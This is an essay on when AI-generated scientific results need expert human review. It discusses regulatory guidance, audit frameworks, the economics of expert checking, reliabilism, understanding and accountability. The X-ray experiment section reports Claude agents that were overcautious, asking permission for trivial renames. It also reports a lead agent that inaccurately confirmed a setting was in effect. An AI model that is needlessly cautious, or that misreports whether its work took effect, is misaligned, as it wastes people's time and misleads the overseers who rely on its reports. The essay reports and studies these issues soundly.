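The FDA has not made the draft final. Its page for the document was still labeled "Not for implementation" in 2026, and no final version appears in the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* for 12 January to 20 October. So companies may follow the 2025 framework but don't have to. The same list includes a final general guideline on model-informed drug development, dated 3 June. In January the agency also published ten principles for good AI practice, developed with the European Medicines Agency, according to its page *Artificial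 Intelligence for Drug Development*. The draft excludes drug discovery, so an AI system can propose a thousand candidate molecules without coming under it. The framework becomes relevant once a company uses a model's output to argue that one of them is safe.

The FDA's device centre is considering a similar scheme for generative AI. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes a discussion paper from August that rates a device by how independently it acts and what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. The centre is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, with clinicians reviewing a sample of the device's outputs. This makes sense for errors that doctors can notice and correct, but monitoring comes too late for a patient sent home after a dangerous dose.

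### Checking that the check fits the claim

The FDA's framework helps a company decide how much checking to do, while Eigner and colleagues' framework is about whether the checks addressed the right claim. It reserves four decisions for a person. Before the run, the person states the claims and what would count as success. After the tools finish, the person reviews how the software read any ambiguous claim, such as the 0.37 in the framework's trial run. After an audit compares the artefacts with the claims, the person decides what to do about each mismatch. Finally, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts.

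An AI system can do the audit. It is given the original claims and the final artefacts but not the reasoning of whoever built them. It translates each artefact literally back into a sentence, such as "the code checks the identity for a = 2, b = 3 only". It also changes one detail at a time and reruns the check. For example, if the claim is that 6 divides n³ − n for every n, replacing 6 with 12 should make the check fail, because n³ − n is 6 when n = 2. If the check still passes, the artefact does not use that number.

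Each claim then gets one of five verdicts, and if several apply, the worst one counts. Eigner and colleagues rank "statement changed" as worse than "not proven". This is sensible, since a proof of a different statement leads readers to believe that an open question has been answered, which a failed proof does not.

People can't make these decisions carefully for thousands of results, so Eigner and colleagues suggest referring claims to a person when there is an ambiguous reading, an incomplete back-translation, disagreement between tools or a serious mismatch. Claims need less attention when different kinds of tool have proved them and their back-translations are exact.

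Nobody has tested whether this works. Eigner and colleagues ran the tools on two claims but did not run the audit, and they have not measured how many mismatches it finds or how long it takes. In their version, one AI model writes the artefacts for every tool, the back-translations and the audit. If it misreads a claim, it may do so in the same way each time, so the framework currently fails the condition about independent errors. They recognise this and suggest repeating the audit on a sample with a different model or a person.

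### Low-risk steps in an X-ray experiment

The same choice arises many times an hour when AI agents run an instrument. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) describe three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory in which one scientist directed a team of Claude agents to map films of tiny crystals. They recommend that such systems accept low-risk decisions automatically and leave safety-critical actions and judgement calls to a person. They base this advice on experience and did not test it. In their sessions, the agent that operated the instrument was so cautious that it asked permission to slightly change a sample's name.

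Changing a name is a good candidate for automatic acceptance, because anyone can change it back. Moving the stage that holds the sample is riskier, but fixed limits on the motors protect against the worst mistakes. Steps that look routine are harder to judge. In the third session, the scientist wanted to allow measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. Another agent found and fixed the fault in the code.

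The lead agent had checked that the software stored the right number, but it needed to check that the instrument would use it. A program could have done this by comparing the recorded positions with the setting. The error did fairly little harm, but errors at such an instrument can't always be undone, because instrument time is scarce and measuring a sample can permanently change it.

Luthra and colleagues' audit of the transcripts from the three sessions found 392 corrections. The scientist was the first to catch 57 of the errors, about one in seven, and caught several of them by looking at plots. For instance, the scientist saw that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and that the software had fitted orientations where there was no real signal. The share is only a rough guide, because an AI model did the counting and the count leaves out errors that nobody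 noticed. But a scientist who had approved settings all day without looking at the data would probably have missed most of the errors this scientist caught.

### What an expert's time buys

The five conditions don't show how much an expert would add. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 results, of which 50 are wrong. A check catches 45 of the wrong ones and passes everything else, so 955 results pass, five of them wrong. An expert needs five hours to read a result and catches 80% of the remaining errors. To read all 955, the expert would work 4,775 hours, more than two years full-time, and find four errors, or one for about every 1,194 hours of reading.

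Now suppose that another 30 results misstate their claim in a way the check can't see, as happened with several Lean formalisations. The same 955 results pass, but 35 of them are wrong, and the expert catches 28. The cost falls to about 171 hours for each error. In general,

hours per error caught = h / (q·d)

where h is the reading time per result, q is the share of passing results that are wrong, and d is the share of those errors that the expert catches. The expert is no faster or sharper in the second case. The cost is a seventh of what it was because q has risen from 0.5% to 3.7%.

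The check's record would look the same in both cases. If its developers test it only on the kinds of error it can detect, it catches 90% of them either way, but in the second case it caught only 45 of all 80 wrong results, or 56%. To find this out, somebody has to read some of the passing results, though not all of them. Suppose the expert reads 100 at random, which takes 500 hours. If 35 of the 955 passing results are wrong, the expert will find at least one error about 95% of the time. If only five are wrong, the chance is about 35%. A sample with no errors is therefore decent evidence against a large hidden problem, but it can't show that the error rate is as low as 0.5%.

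Triage lowers the cost further if there are signs that a result may be wrong. Suppose warning signs like those Eigner and colleagues list flag 150 of the 955 results, including 25 of the 30 misstatements and none of the other five errors.

| What the expert reads | Results | Wrong results | Hours | Errors caught | Hours per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All passing results, no hidden misstatements | 955 | 5 | 4,775 | 4 | 1,194 |
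| All passing results, 30 hidden misstatements | 955 | 35 | 4,775 | 28 | 171 |
| Only those with a warning sign | 150 | 25 | 750 | 20 | 38 |
| Only those without one | 805 | 10 | 4,025 | 8 | 503 |

An expert with 1,000 hours could read all 150 results with a warning sign and a random 50 of the others. The random 50 can catch claims that every tool misreads in the same way, which produce no warning. They are also the only way to learn whether the warning signs work. The figure of 25 out of 30 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

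The example also overstates the expert's accuracy by assuming that the expert never objects to a sound result. The referee described earlier rejects 5% of sound manuscripts. At that rate, an expert who read all 955 results in the first case would wrongly reject about 48 of them while finding four real errors. When a check has already removed nearly all the errors, most of the expert's objections will be mistaken, and someone has to spend time settling each one.

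*The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* (2026), by Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues, argues that AI's degree of autonomy in science should suit each field rather than follow one blanket policy. The example gives a practical reason to agree. The value of the expert's time changed sevenfold with just thirty misstatements in a thousand results, and fields surely differ by more than that in how often a check fails to test the point of a claim.

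### How the cost of error affects the evidence needed

Whether an error is worth 171 hours of an expert's time depends on what it would cost to leave it in. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid judgements of this kind. The argument, now known as the argument from inductive risk, runs as follows:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
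2. No amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a question of values, so scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects. Anyone would want much stronger evidence for the first, although the statistics could be the same.

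Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to decisions that scientists make long before they accept a conclusion. One case was research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide whether borderline changes in slides of rat liver were tumours, and three evaluations of the same slides gave different counts. Counting every borderline change as a tumour could lead to needless regulation, but counting none could leave a carcinogen undetected. Douglas thought scientists could ask for more evidence because a mistake would be serious. But she did not think values should settle what the slides show, so a scientist may not count a slide as clean because that result would be convenient.

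Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 by rejecting the first premise. He argued that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is instead of accepting or rejecting it. Whoever has to act can then consider that probability together with the consequences of being wrong. Jeffrey also pointed out that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions, so the harm from wrongly accepting it depends on the decision.

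Rudner had anticipated part of this reply. He argued that a scientist who announces a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and so must again decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of confidence in something is not the same as accepting a further claim about that confidence. Douglas's objection is harder to answer. The probability depends on the pathologists' tumour counts, so their decisions about doubtful slides affect it before anyone else sees it.

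Jeffrey's division of labour suits automated checks quite well. A check with a measured error rate can come with a statement that about 0.5% of passing results are wrong, and users can weigh that against what they would lose from an error. By the formula above, reading a result is worth the expert's time if the loss from an uncaught error would exceed h / (q·d) hours. A mathematician deciding which of the 955 results to study next might lose about 40 hours to a wrong one, and should skip the expert in both versions of the example. A company about to give patients a drug based on one of the results should pay for the expert in both versions. The mathematician and the company are both right on the same evidence, so a check can be enough for one user and not for another. For a formal proof of a well-understood statement, the chance of error is so low that nearly every user would reach the same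 decision.

But the user has to know the 0.5% figure. In the example with the hidden misstatements, a user who relied on the check's test record would have put the risk at a seventh of its true value. People who build checks also make some decisions for users. Eigner and colleagues' statistical tool counts a result as supported when p is below 0.05, and it corrects for the number of tests only if the user asks. That threshold may be fine for choosing which of twenty effects to study further, but it is far too loose for deciding which of twenty drugs to give to patients. If the tool's report gives the p-value and the number of tests, each user can at least set a stricter threshold.

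## Whether a correct result also needs a human who understands it

If users know that 0.5% of the results that pass a check are wrong, they can decide whether to rely on such a result without understanding why it is true. But a validator may also understand why the result is right, or judge what it is for.

Clinical trials have established that lithium prevents relapses of bipolar disorder, so doctors can prescribe it with confidence even though pharmacologists still can't fully explain how it works. Patients still have to judge whether steadier moods are worth a risk of kidney damage, because neither a trial nor an explanation can settle that.

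A mathematical proof can also assure someone that a result is true without giving them much understanding of why. The first n odd numbers add up to n². This is true for n = 1, and if it is true for n, then adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². Every step is correct, but the result still looks like a coincidence. A grid of dots makes the reason visible. Adding an L-shaped border of 3 dots to a single dot makes a 2-by-2 square, adding a border of 5 makes a 3-by-3 square, and so on. Someone who sees this can guess that a cube grows in the same way, whereas checking the algebra alone gives no reason to think of cubes. The cube's first three layers contain 1, 7 and 19 dots, which add up to 3³.

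### Relying on what works

Some philosophers argue that assurance is all anyone needs to rely on a result. They are responding to a problem Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to people who don't know all the steps that matter for justifying its output, and nobody could know all the steps of a large simulation.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, answer with a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Alvin Goldman, who developed the view, compared such a process to an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but only a reliable one is likely to make the next cup good. Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, holds that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

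Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that it does. Verification and validation test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its answers match measurements. Robustness analysis checks whether quite different models give the same results. A method's history shows where it has worked and where it has failed. Experts judge whether the assumptions are sensible, though Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak evidence by itself because it can be idiosyncratic.

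Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, makes a similar case for AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Inkeri Koskinen had argued that scientists cope with what they don't understand by trusting a colleague who does, and that no such colleague exists for a neural network. Ortmann replies that scientists need only good evidence that the network is reliable in the context where they use it, from researchers they can trust to have tested it properly. AlphaFold2 had an unusually good test in 2020, a blind contest in which it predicted structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. For many of them, its predictions were about as accurate as the experimental results.

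The reliabilist case rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can follow every step of a large computation.
2. A belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the steps.
3. People can find out from the outside whether a process is reliable.
4. Someone who relies on a result needs a reliable source but doesn't need an explanation.

Julian Newman disputes the claim that large computations have to be opaque. Newman attributes opacity to poor engineering, because well-designed software consists of modules that people can inspect and correct. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also hides detail on purpose, so that a programmer can use a module without knowing how it works. Newman's advice is sound for ordinary software but helps little with a neural network, because no programmer wrote its rules.

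Humphreys objected to judging a process only by how often it succeeds. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) illustrates this with a face-recognition program that nearly always identifies the right suspect, then misidentifies one person. A single error barely changes the success rate, but Humphreys thinks it can be grave enough that people should stop calling the program reliable. Durán replies that such errors occur when some ground for calling the program reliable was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he proposes conditions for suspending or revising the judgment that a program is reliable. It may be simpler to keep the error rate separate from the harm, as Jeffrey recommended, because a program can be reliable and still not reliable enough to convict someone on its output alone.

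Judging reliability from the outside is also difficult because a program can score highly without detecting what it is meant to detect. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) discusses a 2016 network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals with roughly 95% accuracy. When its developers, Wu and Zhang, assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%. The network had therefore probably found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but not necessarily a difference in criminality. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West pointed out that the non-criminals in the published examples seemed to be faintly smiling. Besides technical performance, Durán wants evidence that a program uses a field's concepts properly and that the relevant communities have scrutinised its results, but does not say how to weigh these when they conflict.

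Robustness analysis can also miss errors that the models share. Durán and Formanek give the example of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other whole populations. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but both used the same starting conditions.

### Reliability in a new domain

A record of success applies only to conditions like those that produced it. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The software tried to store a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed in a format that could hold numbers only up to 32,767. The value had never exceeded this limit on Ariane 4, but it did on Ariane 5, which flew a different path. The rocket was lost about 37 seconds after launch.

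In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman points out that an AI system can be reliable over a local range of inputs and unreliable over all possible ones. A system's measured accuracy therefore depends on the mix of inputs it was tested on. Suppose a tool is right on 99% of familiar inputs and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of the test cases are unfamiliar, it scores 97%. In a laboratory where half the inputs are unfamiliar, it would be right only 79.5% of the time.

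Users often can't tell which situation they are in. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, gives the example of programs that analyse medical images. Computer scientists often develop and validate them, and clinicians then adopt them without full access to the training data or a systematic account of where the programs fail.

The remedy is to test the tool again on cases from the new domain whose right answers are known. Experts have to supply those answers when there are too few measurements to do so. Durán and Formanek say that certain simulations in climate science, where validation data are scarce, are justified largely by expert knowledge. Reliabilists therefore depend most on experts where the evidence for checking the experts is scarcest.

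### When the source no longer matters

The philosopher Eamon Duede avoids most of these difficulties by limiting what an opaque network's output is used for. Duede argues that opacity causes trouble when people treat the output as a finding, but not when they treat it as a lead and justify the eventual finding in some other way.

Duede's best example comes from knot theory. In 2021, mathematicians working with DeepMind suspected a connection between the geometry of a knot and its signature, a number from a different branch of the theory. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, well above chance, and three of the measurements accounted for most of its success. The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity and guessed a formula. They then found counterexamples, corrected the formula, and proved the corrected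 version with a proof that readers can check without knowing about the network.

Another example is a deep neural network that predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur. It scored 0.85 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the best existing theory. Researchers found that three known physical quantities explained nearly all the variation in its predictions. In 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched its score with a formula with only two adjustable parameters. Their result made the network look unnecessary, but it doesn't undermine Duede's argument, because any improved theory needed its own evidence anyway.

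The same reasoning covers a proof that Lean has checked, whichever model wrote it, but not a prediction that nobody tests in another way. Scientists use many of AlphaFold2's predictions without testing them, because determining each structure in a laboratory would take too long, so they still have to rely on the system's track record. Zakharova (2025) argues in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that such predictions can count as scientific knowledge despite their opacity, provided they are properly integrated into the collective work of science.

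### The case for understanding

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but say that science aims at more than knowledge. They argue that one indispensable aim is for people to collectively understand the world, pass this understanding on, and use it for human ends. They already assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of research, so better models would not make their argument obsolete.

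Heidari and Mohseni think understanding is valuable in itself. They also think it lets people notice and correct failures, including those of AI systems, and that a society can't govern itself if nobody in it can contest the knowledge it acts on. They concede that the argument about failures would be weaker if people could independently confirm that an AI system was reliable and had the right aims.

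From this they derive a two-part test for giving a research task to AI:

1. The scientific community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so.
2. Accountable people still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

Whether a correct result also needs a human who understands it depends on the task. Researchers can let software screen thousands of abstracts for a literature review, because most of the understanding comes from putting the studies together. An ethnographer who had a chatbot conduct the interviews would change the research itself, because the relationship with the participants is the method. When researchers check that their own results reproduce, they can delegate much of the work, but they should make the final judgement about what the results mean.

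Nobody can see whether a researcher thought about a result before asking a model. Heidari and Mohseni therefore suggest using examinations, talks and replies to reviewers to test understanding, by checking whether people can answer for their work without AI. Heidari discloses that the wording of the two-part test originated in suggestions from Claude, but by their own standard this matters less than whether they can defend it.

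Heidari and Mohseni also distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A finding is verified if somebody has checked its correctness by methods the field accepts. It is understood if people in the field can also explain, defend and contest it. They propose four rules for managing the gap:

1. A paper that reports an AI-found result states whether any human can explain why it holds.
2. Authors say so when their argument relies on a finding that nobody understands.
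3. Funders pay for the work of understanding verified findings, and institutions give credit for it.
4. This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, that many others depend on, or that bear on what people should pursue.

The first rule is a little weak, because a finding that only one elderly specialist can explain would satisfy it. Heidari and Mohseni want understanding that is spread across a community and outlasts its members.

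People may use a verified finding before anyone understands it, so the rules don't hold back a treatment that works in trials. An exception for urgent need also lets researchers leave the investigation and interpretation entirely to AI, for example when a faster result would save many lives. The stakes must be exceptional, and the people affected or their legitimate representatives must decide democratically to use the exception. Researchers must disclose the decision and prioritize understanding the results later. People choose the goals throughout. An emergency may leave no time for a democratic decision, so a country would probably have to settle in advance who can make it.

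### Mistaking access for understanding

The labels are useful only if scientists know what they understand, and Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, give reasons to doubt that they do. Scientists whose model accurately predicts a phenomenon may overestimate how deeply they understand that phenomenon. They may also believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. And they may think a tool is free of any point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

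In experiments that Messeri and Crockett describe, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better, although they had no basis for this. People who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge. These experiments suggest that authors' reports that they understand a result are poor evidence that they do. The experiments were not about scientists using current AI systems, so they don't show how common the problem is in research.

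An examiner could ask people to use an idea instead of summarising it, for instance by working out what the rule about odd numbers becomes in three dimensions. Conversation alone is a weak test, since the sociologist Harry Collins answered questions about gravitational waves well enough to pass for a physicist.

### What proofs are for

William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal, argued in a 1994 essay that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's computer proof arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

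Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved a series of powerful theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians began to leave the subject, and some advised students to avoid it because Thurston was cleaning it out. He didn't think the subject was exhausted, and concluded that he had given people theorems when they also wanted ways of thinking. In later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into sharing the ideas behind his results, and many others joined in. An AI system that releases hundreds of manuscripts in a day could drive researchers out of a field in the same way, though one mathematician's experience is only weak evidence that it will.

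### An anaesthetic, an oracle and a proof

Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked. Reliabilists accept this practice because doctors could see within minutes whether a patient was unconscious. Heidari and Mohseni also approve of using such a treatment, and would label it verified but not yet understood.

Understanding made more difference when anaesthesia went wrong. A few people inherit a muscle disorder that makes certain inhaled anaesthetics raise their temperature dangerously. When doctors identified this inherited reaction in 1960, it killed most of the patients who had it. Researchers later traced it to a release of calcium inside the muscles. Doctors now treat it with a drug that blocks this release, and fewer than one in ten of these patients die. The treatment did not depend on explaining how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, so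 even partial understanding can save lives.

Heidari and Mohseni also imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly and never explains why. People could learn that it was reliable only by asking questions they could check in another way, and thousands of correct answers would still be little evidence that it could answer harder questions. Even if everyone knew the oracle was perfect, it could give a correct answer to a question nobody meant to ask, as Aletheia did with 50 of the Erdős problems, and it would take someone who knows the field to notice. People would also have to choose the questions, and they couldn't carry on the research if the oracle stopped working.

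On either view, mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis now, without waiting for people to understand its long formal proof. Theorems that assumed the hypothesis now hold without that assumption. A reliabilist needs nothing more to justify believing it. For Thurston, or for Heidari and Mohseni, much of the work remains. A mathematician who wants to prove similar results about other functions would need the ideas in the proof. An AI system might also prove those results, so the practical value of understanding depends partly on how much people want to be able to work without such systems.

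### Lost time and borrowed knowledge

If AI working alone would find a cure years sooner, some patients will die because people insisted on leading the research. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their rules don't delay treatments that already work, and that the exception for urgent need covers extreme cases. They add that using something nobody understands leaves people less able to foresee and correct the consequences. But they admit that money spent on explaining results that already work can't go towards finding new ones.

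The exception would probably miss many of the lives at stake. Suppose human-led research delays each of 100 treatments by a year, and each would save 50 people a year. No single treatment looks exceptional, but the delays together cause 5,000 deaths. Where a good trial or check exists, it seems better to let AI do the research and to work on understanding the results afterwards, as doctors did with anaesthetics. This would mean relaxing Heidari and Mohseni's advice that researchers should interpret results themselves.

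Another objection is that scientists have always relied on knowledge they don't have themselves. Few researchers could do their statistical software's calculations by hand. Heidari and Mohseni answer that somebody still understands the method and can be questioned about it. When AI does the work, possibly nobody understands it. Earlier tools also left people to judge the output, but AI can judge it too.

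This is a real difference, but people can also lose their understanding of a human-made proof if nobody passes it on. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, runs to more than 10,000 pages and was written by about a hundred mathematicians. Few people now know it well, and several of them have spent decades writing a simpler version, partly so that the knowledge isn't lost when they die. People may come to understand a machine-made proof by doing the same kind of work on it.

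### When each view calls for an expert

Reliabilists think experts are needed mainly to assess the process, and seldom to read individual results. Experts help choose the tests, decide whether a new use is close enough to the old one, and investigate serious failures. A routine result from a well-tested process, used within its tested range, doesn't need an expert reader.

Heidari and Mohseni would also want experts involved after a result has passed its check, because somebody has to be able to explain it. This doesn't have to happen for every result at once. Mathematicians could start with the results in OpenAI's October release that many others will build on, and leave lemmas that nobody uses for later.

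Neither view gives experts the right to decide what a result is for. Even if pharmacologists one day explain exactly how lithium works, patients will still have to decide whether to take it. Heidari and Mohseni leave hypotheses, methods and interpretation to researchers, and goals and uses to the people affected and the institutions that represent them. They accept that the two groups sometimes have to decide jointly, for example on how much evidence is enough when an error would have serious consequences.

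## What it means to answer for a result

People will sometimes accept a wrong result, however carefully they decide how much evidence is enough. Accountability is the duty to explain such an error, correct it and bear the consequences. An identifiable person or organisation has this duty from the day of publication, before anyone knows of an error.

Causing an error, being accountable for it, deserving blame for it and being legally liable for it are different things. The model caused the sign error in OpenAI's October release, and OpenAI was accountable for it because it had published the manuscript. Blame requires some fault, such as carelessness, and OpenAI's share was probably small, since it had warned readers that results without a formal proof could have problems. Legal liability depends on a law or contract and usually on somebody's loss, and a wrong sign in a day-old preprint is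 unlikely to have cost anyone money. Deserving credit for a success is also separate, and people can dispute it even when nothing has gone wrong, as they did over the uncited ideas in the August results.

Someone can also be accountable without having caused the error or deserving blame. A laboratory head may have to correct a paper because a supplier sent the wrong antibody. The supplier may owe a refund, but readers need the correction from the people who made the claim. An AI system can explain its error and sometimes write a correction, but it has no money or position to lose, and if users abandon it, the developer bears the loss.

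### Relying on work one cannot check

Accountability matters in science because researchers constantly use results that they can't check. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asks how a belief can be rational when the believer has no evidence for it. Hardwig believes in relativity but struggled with first-year calculus and can't read the books that support the theory. Hardwig answers that one person can have good reasons to believe that another person has good reasons for a belief. But the case for relativity is no stronger after Hardwig learns that physicists have evidence for it, so a chain of such reasons has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

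Hardwig's main example is a particle-physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. It reports how often a beam of high-energy light produces "charmed" particles. Improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then examined more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors could not have explained how the team reached a given number in the paper.

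Hardwig offers two ways to describe this. Either a person can know something without having the evidence or even fully understanding it, or only the group knows it, and each author should say "we know" instead of "I know". Either way, each author depends on the others' competence and honesty. In a later paper, Hardwig concluded that much of our knowledge ultimately rests on the trustworthiness of the people who produce it.

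Kristina Rolin objected in *Gender and Trust in Science* (2002) that the people scientists find credible are not always trustworthy, and that Hardwig overlooked how communities help guarantee trustworthiness. This fits the evidence that credentials and fluency are poor guides to expertise.

In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) argues that scientists don't need to trust one another. Machery thinks they can instead rely on colleagues by using good indicators of their competence and intentions. A baseball manager relies on hitters in the same way. Even the best hitters miss more often than they hit, so a manager who picks one assumes only that the player can hit and will try. One of Machery's examples is a senior scientist who discovered that a junior colleague had invented exciting data. Someone in that position can continue doing research without trusting people blindly.

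This is good advice, and much of it applies to AI, although it is unclear whether a program tries to do anything. But it does not change who has a duty to correct errors. The senior scientist had been promoting the invented data, and so would have to correct them regardless of how much trust was involved.

### Whether anyone can vouch for an opaque system

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, builds on Hardwig's account and argues that it no longer holds when science relies on AI. Koskinen follows a common view in philosophy that we can only trust agents who can betray us and take responsibility for what they do. A colleague who invents data betrays the people who used them. A bridge can't betray anyone, so someone who crosses it relies on the bridge and trusts its engineers. In the same way, a scientist can use an instrument without understanding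 it, provided that somebody else understands it and takes responsibility for it, including for any value judgements in its design, such as how it should classify borderline cases.

No one can answer for how a large neural network works, since even its developers can't follow how it reaches a result. Koskinen describes a small, colourful printed patch that makes image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else is in the picture. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler mistake. Koskinen concludes that scientists now depend on AI in a way they used to depend only on people, but have no one they could reasonably trust to answer for how it works.

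Koskinen considers two possible solutions. Koskinen thinks Durán and Formanek's appeal to a record of success describes current practice well, but a record cannot take responsibility. Other philosophers treat a scientist and a tool as a single extended agent. If the human part of this agent must be able to notice when something goes wrong, an opaque system does not meet the requirement. If the human part does not need this ability, the agent may be unable to justify its claims publicly to colleagues.

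In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) replies that Koskinen asks too much. Peters thinks people can take responsibility for a system by designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it is reliable, even if they don't fully understand its inner workings. Parents can't follow what goes on in a three-year-old's brain, but they usually have to answer for the damage the child does. Researchers don't fully know their own minds either, so if responsibility required full understanding, they couldn't answer even for their own conclusions. Peters also worries that Koskinen's view would let developers excuse themselves by pointing out that their systems are opaque.

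In *Living with Uncertainty*, a second reply from the same year, Peters says Koskinen answered that developers can be morally and legally responsible for a tool without being able to take "informed epistemic responsibility" for it. Taking that kind of responsibility would require someone who could explain, on request, why the tool classified each case as it did. Peters responds that developers can learn a good deal about this, for example by masking part of an image and seeing whether the classification changes. Some uncertainty remains, as it does with human classifiers, so Peters suggests that responsibility comes in degrees.

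The child example supports Koskinen's distinction more than it supports Peters. Parents may have to pay for a window their child breaks, but nobody would accept the child's sum as correct because the parents are liable for damage. The comparison with researchers' minds is better, though researchers can usually set out their evidence for others to check. AI systems can often do this too, by writing a proof or a statistical script. Koskinen accepts that opacity does no harm if scientists justify a result separately, so the argument applies mainly to outputs that serve as evidence themselves, such as a network's classification of a million images. For those, the most anyone can offer is trustworthy people who have tested the network properly, as Ortmann asks.

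### Whether one must be able to make a judgement to answer for it

Many people would say that nobody should answer for a judgement they couldn't have made. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. To answer for a judgement, a person must explain it and defend it against objections.
2. Only someone who understands the grounds for a judgement can explain and defend it.
3. Someone who understands the grounds that well could have made the judgement.
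4. So whoever answers for a judgement must be able to make it.

Making a judgement here means assessing a result, which is easier than discovering it. A referee can judge that a proof is right without being able to invent it. Even so, the conclusion is demanding, because it would require an expert to answer for every AI-produced result, however good the checks are.

A guarantor is a named person who answers for a whole piece of work, including the parts that others did. Even a large physics collaboration could have one. In 2015, two experiments at CERN published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors. No guarantor could personally reassess every calibration behind that measurement, but one could identify the group responsible for each calibration and ask that group to explain it.

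Guarantors of this kind can face real consequences. In September 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The team later traced the anomaly mainly to a loose fibre-optic cable and corrected the result. Its spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, resigned in March 2012 after a divided vote of no confidence, even though nobody expects a spokesperson to check every cable personally.

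An engineer who signs for an aircraft's landing gear usually could not have made the steel or judged it by eye. The engineer answers for the strength the design requires and the tests the steel had to pass. Similarly, a journal editor publishes papers they could not have refereed, and answers for choosing referees who could, acting sensibly on their reports, and publishing a correction if necessary.

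These cases show that the first premise is too strong, because people can meet the duty to explain by making sure that somebody else can explain. A defender of the argument could reply that none of these people answers for the content, since the engineer vouches for the tests and the editor for the refereeing. This seems right, and it leaves a weaker premise, that whoever answers for a result must be able to explain and defend the choice of check. They should be able to say what the check covers, how often it passes wrong results, and why that is good enough for the purpose.

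The weaker premise saves experts' time, but their knowledge is still needed. Someone who knows a little mathematics can defend using a proof assistant to show that 6 always divides n³ − n. But in the aspirin example, the person with the calculator could not have defended checking only the division, because a chemist was needed to see that the amount of each ingredient mattered.

In the counterexamples, the spokesperson, the engineer and the editor can each turn to someone who can judge the content. If an AI system has done the whole analysis, there may be nobody who can. A check with a known error rate can take that person's place, because the people who tested it have evidence that its results are reliable, and Hardwig's chain can end with them. Where no such check exists, as with an interpretation or a claim of importance, someone must still be able to judge the content.

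### Blame without control

Even a person who chose the check well may have been unable to prevent the error. Andreas Matthias described a general form of this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to act differently. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer passes control to the user through the instructions, which can be unwritten. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

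Machines that learn don't fit this rule. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and nobody in the building chose to cause the delay. Matthias argues that in such cases nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible, a problem known as the responsibility gap. Most AI models used in research don't change their settings after release, but their users can't predict their answers to new problems, so a similar argument applies.

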